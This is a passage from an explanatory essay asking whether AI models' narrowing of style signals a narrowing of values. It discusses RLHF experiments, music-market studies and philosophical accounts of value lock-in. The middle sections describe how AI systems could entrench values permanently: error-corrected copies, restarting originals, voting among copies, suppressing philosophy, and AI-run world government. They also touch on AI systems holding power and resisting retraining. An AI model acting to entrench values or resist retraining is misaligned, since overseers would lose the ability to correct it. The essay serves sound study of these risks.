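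With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the trained side became the default on 92% of questions when the labels were unanimous, 93% with a 75/25 split and 70% with a 55/45 split. At β = 0.2, the figures were 52%, 58% and 47%, so the defaults hardly changed. These percentages are less reliable than those for SFT because many of the RLHF models assigned most of their probability to replies other than the two answer letters.

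This fits the calculations for plain and ornate prose under a weak penalty, and it supports the premise that a process that narrows taste can also narrow values. But the experiments used a deliberately one-sided signal, and each condition had only one training run. Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to represent deployed chatbots, whose training combines many goals.

The experiments also don't show that a narrow style is a sign of narrow values. The same kind of training could narrow both, but a developer might apply it to only one. A model could compare time to a river in every answer and still describe five positions on euthanasia fairly. To test the connection, researchers could train a model only on choices between plain and ornate prose, then check whether the range of its moral and political answers had changed. If it hadn't, repetitive metaphors would be poor evidence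 of narrow values.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several views in use. The developer sets a target for how often each view should appear, and training penalizes the model for departing from it. At the optimum, each view's share of the answers is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w

where w runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which matches it exactly. Suppose ordinary RLHF would make 98% of answers individualist and the target is 60%. With w = 0.5, the share would be about 90%. In two preliminary tests, a practical version of the method moved a model's answers on one value closer to the target while rewarding a particular side of another. Someone still has to choose the target, however, and people who disagree about individualism may also disagree about how often a chatbot should favor it.

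### Can an early lead last if nobody enforces it?

Even if models narrow both taste and values, lock-in also requires something to keep people from drifting away again. Experiments with music have shown that popularity can sometimes do this without any law or authority.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download those they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

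In effect, they ran the same history eight times. The results differed more between worlds than between groups of people who had chosen independently, so the songs' appeal alone did not determine their success. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than among the independent listeners. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

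The songs that independent listeners liked best still rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Within any one world, people would have seemed to share a taste, but part of that agreement came from which songs happened to become popular early.

A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could last. In a market with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the popularity ranking of songs and showed it to people. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inverted ranking did not last across the market as a whole.

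*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, gives one reason a lead can fade. If enough people ignore popularity and choose what they think is best, their choices give others a reason to do the same. The better option then gains ground and may eventually overtake the leader.

Suppose two songs compete and the less appealing one has an early lead. Of the people who judge for themselves, 90% choose the better song, and everyone else takes whichever song is ahead. The better song can overtake only if it gets more than half of the new downloads, which requires at least 56% of people to judge for themselves. If the followers instead copy earlier choices in proportion to each song's share, the better song eventually reaches 90% of downloads even if very few people judge for themselves, though this may take a very long time.

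A chatbot that nearly always gives its most likely answer is closer to the first case, and it also hides the alternatives. Every visitor to the music site could see all 48 songs, whatever their ranking, but someone who asks a chatbot for one metaphor about time may see only the comparison to a river. An early lead may therefore be harder to overturn when a model determines what people see.

The comparison also fits the river metaphor less well because lucky starts made the music worlds differ, whereas models from different companies mostly favor the same image. This suggests a common cause, such as shared training data or a real preference among writers, more than separate accidents. But model families aren't independent worlds. Developers train on the same web and on one another's outputs, so an accident early in that shared history could have affected them all.

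The music experiments are also limited evidence about lasting taste. Each person took part only once, and a download records a choice without showing whether the person's taste had changed. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, with their advertising, reviews and media attention.

### How values are supposed to stay locked in

The best-known accounts of value lock-in rely on much stronger forces than popularity. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes how people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially everything people can, to make their values last far into the future. They might build AI agents that share their goals, specify in detail what the agents must bring about, or upload their own minds. If one group then came to dominate the world, probably by conquest, no rival values would remain to displace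 its own.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain how such a system might keep its values from changing:

1. The founders record their values in an AI system that can judge new situations, which is far more precise than a written constitution.
2. They store many copies in different places and use digital error correction, so that neither accidents nor copying mistakes alter the record.
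3. When the working systems face a difficult decision, they restart an original copy, which has had no chance to drift, and ask it what to do.
4. Several copies with slightly different backgrounds vote, which cancels out random changes in any one of them.
5. If some line of thought still threatens the founding values, the institution keeps its systems away from it. In the extreme case, it stops all progress in philosophy.

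Finnveden and colleagues then consider what brought earlier regimes down. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders die, and their successors may want something else. New technology favors new ideas, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. People also rebel. A world government run by loyal AI systems could avoid most of these threats, since it would face no foreign army, and its AI systems wouldn't age and could outnumber any rebels.

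They claim only that this is possible, not that it is likely. The strongest version of the claim assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Schliesser objects that this amounts to assuming something close to world peace.

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes several ways lock-in could happen without a single world power. One country could use AI to enforce a constitution within its own borders, or two countries could build AI systems that enforce a treaty between them. If defense became much easier than attack, for example between distant star systems, whoever settled a territory first might keep it indefinitely. Rulers could also make their power permanent in stages, by securing it for 10 years and using that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in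 escape velocity".

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality would make values stable, because firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and their values still change. Software can be copied forever, but programmers keep altering it and it stops working well. The restarts and votes are meant to solve this problem, though Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that they would work than that information can be preserved. They find no specific reason why such safeguards must fail, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

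### What keeps a dominant style in place?

A dominant style depends on defaults, reused data and scale, none of which requires anyone to want the style to last.

Defaults are the closest match to MacAskill's account. He is concerned with rulers who could change course but never do, and a company that could easily vary its chatbot's metaphors may also have little reason to bother. But the company is less committed to its defaults than a ruler who will fight to preserve a creed, and it will drop the river metaphor as soon as users complain or a new model happens to produce a different one.

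The storage that Finnveden and colleagues describe uses error correction to preserve an exact record of the founders' values. Training on a model's outputs passes on only a tendency, which can grow stronger, weaken or turn into something else at each step. Reusing data in this way could therefore reduce the number of styles in use without preserving any particular one, which makes it a poor way to protect a specific set of values.

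Scale helps a style become dominant, because when a few models serve very many people, a style common in one model's output spreads quickly. But the companies that run the models can also correct it quickly, since one update reaches every user. Scale therefore helps the style persist only if those companies leave it in place.

One route to lock-in in the long-run theories resembles the case of taste more closely. Finnveden and colleagues think values might stabilize without much deliberate effort if all major technologies already existed, people no longer died of old age, developers could easily give AI systems any goal, and no goal made a system better at gaining power. None of these four conditions holds today, so a narrowing of taste now can't show whether values would stabilize this way.

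AI systems could also lock in values without changing what users value. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences people choose. If such systems held power, their values would matter even if no human shared them. MacAskill also suggests that moral progress may need new minds that form their views without too much pressure from the old ones, much as Max Planck thought science advances when a new generation replaces its elders. Training each model on its predecessor's answers could weaken that source of change.

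For this route, the experiments on one-sided training are more relevant than any study of readers' tastes. They show that training can quickly set a model's default on a value, and that the default survives training that restores other abilities. They don't show that a model would resist further training that would change its values, which a lasting institution would require.

### Which way do the differences cut?

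People seek novelty in taste, which gives taste some protection against lock-in that values lack. A reader may tire of river metaphors, but few people stop believing that cruelty is wrong because they have heard it too often. If taste stayed narrow for many years anyway, there would be more reason to worry about values. We would learn much less about values if taste recovered, because boredom might have caused the recovery. The backlash against AI style is therefore only weak reassurance about values.

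A style is also easier to abandon than a value. A copywriter can stop using a phrase immediately, while someone who rejects their community's moral views may lose friends, work or, in some countries, their freedom. Dominant values are therefore likely to last longer than a dominant style. But the same risks make people slower to abandon the values they already have, so chatbots may be less likely to make values uniform in the first place.

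People with firm moral views are probably harder to influence than people choosing between two metaphors, but if their views did change, they might defend the new ones just as firmly. Studies of taste could therefore overestimate how easily models change people's values and underestimate how long a change would last.

Taste and values differ most in how they are enforced. An editor may insist on a house style, but values have often been imposed by armies. MacAskill's examples include the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, in which Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. By 1350, Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Schliesser notes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting lock-in resulted from conquest. Because taste isn't enforced by violence, evidence about it could make the lock-in of values seem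 less likely than it is.

Imposing values by force doesn't always work, and it can provoke opposition. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god but Aten, and after his death the old religion gradually returned. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) warns that many people would find a program to promote "desirable" moral progress repugnant, and that such indignation leads to "political resistance, and worse". Institutions can also protect disagreement. MacAskill credits the US Constitution with helping liberal values persist for over 250 years, and those values include the freedom to criticize them.

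Slanted values, however, are easier to notice than homogenized taste. A reader can't tell from one answer that a metaphor is overused, but can easily see that a reply about abortion takes a side. Developers should therefore hear more complaints about slanted values than about repeated images. Complaints are less likely when most users share the slant or when it consists of leaving something out.

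On balance, these differences suggest that models would narrow people's values less easily than their tastes, but that the narrowing of values would be harder to reverse. Taste is therefore a better guide to how values might start to narrow than to how long the narrowing would last.

### Is agreement a loss?

So far, the argument has assumed that convergence is bad. John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason for thinking so in *On Liberty* (1859). People make mistakes about how to live, he argued, so they need to see different ways of living tried in practice, which he called "experiments of living". If everyone in a society follows the same customs, they have no way to discover that others are better. Mill also thought that people's differing tastes were reason enough not to shape everyone on one model, even if nobody learned anything from the variety.

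MacAskill makes a similar case. According to Reason, he wants a "morally exploratory world" that keeps as many options open as possible. His book, as quoted by Hanson, favors political experiments, more cultural diversity and, ideally, a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible.

But agreement can also be an achievement. Few people think the world would be better if support for slavery were more common. Mill accepted this and expected people to dispute fewer and fewer doctrines as humanity improved. Finnveden and colleagues allow that societies that reflect for long enough might reach similar values from very different starting points. A researcher who measured only how much people disagreed could not distinguish such convergence from harmful lock-in.

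One way to tell them apart is to ask how the agreement came about. If people reach the same conclusion separately, after hearing the objections, each person's judgment adds some evidence that it is right, but most of those judgments add nothing if people copied one another or the same model. In the music experiments, for example, people who saw each other's choices agreed more within each world, but different worlds agreed on different songs. Another test is whether people could still change their minds if someone gave them a good reason.

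This defense of agreement applies better to values than to taste. A moral view may be mistaken, so convergence could mean that people have corrected an error. It is hard to see what error people would correct if they all came to prefer plain prose. Shared taste can still be useful, but only as a convenience, for example when readers know where to find the main point of a report.

Protecting diversity can itself risk locking in values. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which societies must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to limit competition between cultures could itself impose one set of values. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if a chatbot company sets a target for how often each view should appear. The target would keep minority views in circulation, but one company would be choosing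 the mix for all its users.

A more optimistic argument is that uniformity within fields can increase variety across them. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that generative AI makes work within a field more alike and counts this as a real loss. Groups with varied ways of thinking tend to solve complex problems better, and influential scientific papers often combine mostly conventional material with a few unusual elements, which is impossible if those elements disappear. But when AI restates specialist knowledge in a standard form, outsiders can understand it more easily. An economist might then find a use for an idea from biology that technical language had obscured.

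According to Ghafouri, people get this benefit only if they question the model's answers and deliberately combine material from different fields. If they simply accept the answers, they get the narrowing without the benefit. AI's convenience makes it useful but also encourages people to accept its answers, so Ghafouri expects the outcome to depend on users' expertise and on how institutions organize their work.

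The mechanism is plausible, but combining ideas across fields requires people to have different ideas and a common way of expressing them. Current models seem to offer nearly the reverse, since Qiu, Hu and colleagues found that the models' answers were more alike in meaning than in wording. A shared metaphor for time, for example, doesn't help an economist understand biology. The study's prompts weren't designed to test communication between specialists, however, so models may still help there.
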